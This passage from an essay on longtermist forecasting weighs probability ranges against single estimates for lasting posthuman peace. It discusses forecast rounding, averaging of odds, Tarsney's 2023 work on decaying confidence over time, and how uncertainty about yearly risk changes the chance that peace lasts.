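Another reply is that a range is no less arbitrary than a single number. Nobody can explain why the lower end should be 2.4% rather than 1% or 5%. Wide ranges also take a lot of evidence to narrow, and a range from 0 to 100% would never change. If someone found evidence ten times as likely under the conditional claim as under its opposite, the range of 2.4–58% would become 20–93%. That rules out some sceptical positions but still allows nearly every other opinion.

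Perhaps the best defence of exact numbers is the practical one that rounding them can lose information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found in 2018 that rounding forecasts about world politics into a few broad categories made them less accurate. But those forecasts mostly looked months ahead. There is no such evidence for forecasts a thousand years ahead, and an exact figure for posthuman peace may carry no information beyond its first digit.

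People who prefer a single number can show how fragile it is by saying how far a good argument would move it. On the first toss, it is reasonable to give heads a 50% chance whether a coin is known to be fair or has an unknown bias. After ten heads in a row, 50% is still reasonable only for the coin known to be fair. Estimates about posthumans are like the estimate for the coin of unknown bias. The choice of averaging method can also change them a great deal. The ordinary average of 58% and 2.4% is 30%, but the geometric average of the odds, which some forecasters prefer, gives about 15%. If those two figures fairly represent informed opinion, people who settle on a single number this way can say that the conditional claim is probably false. Those who accept the whole range can reject only extreme views, such as 95% or one in a million.

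Christian Tarsney examined how confidence should decline with time in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). He supposed that someone puts the world into a better state, such as survival instead of extinction, but that later events could undo the improvement. A civilisation saved today might die in another disaster. If the yearly risk of such an event stays constant, the chance that the improvement lasts shrinks towards zero, just as it does for peace.

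Tarsney does not conclude that people should ignore the far future. If civilisation spreads through space, the value at stake could grow with the cube of time for a long while, which might make up for a small chance of influencing it. He also worries that this reasoning may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous gains. The reasoning concerns what people should do and doesn't make a vast and happy civilisation any more likely.

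Doubt about the yearly risk also matters. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is zero, the chance that peace lasts 1,000 years is about 43%, mostly from cases where the risk remains but peace survives by luck. The chance that it lasts 10,000 years is about 10%, nearly all from cases where the risk is zero. Giving peace good odds of lasting that long therefore mostly means being confident that posthumans will find a way to make it permanent.
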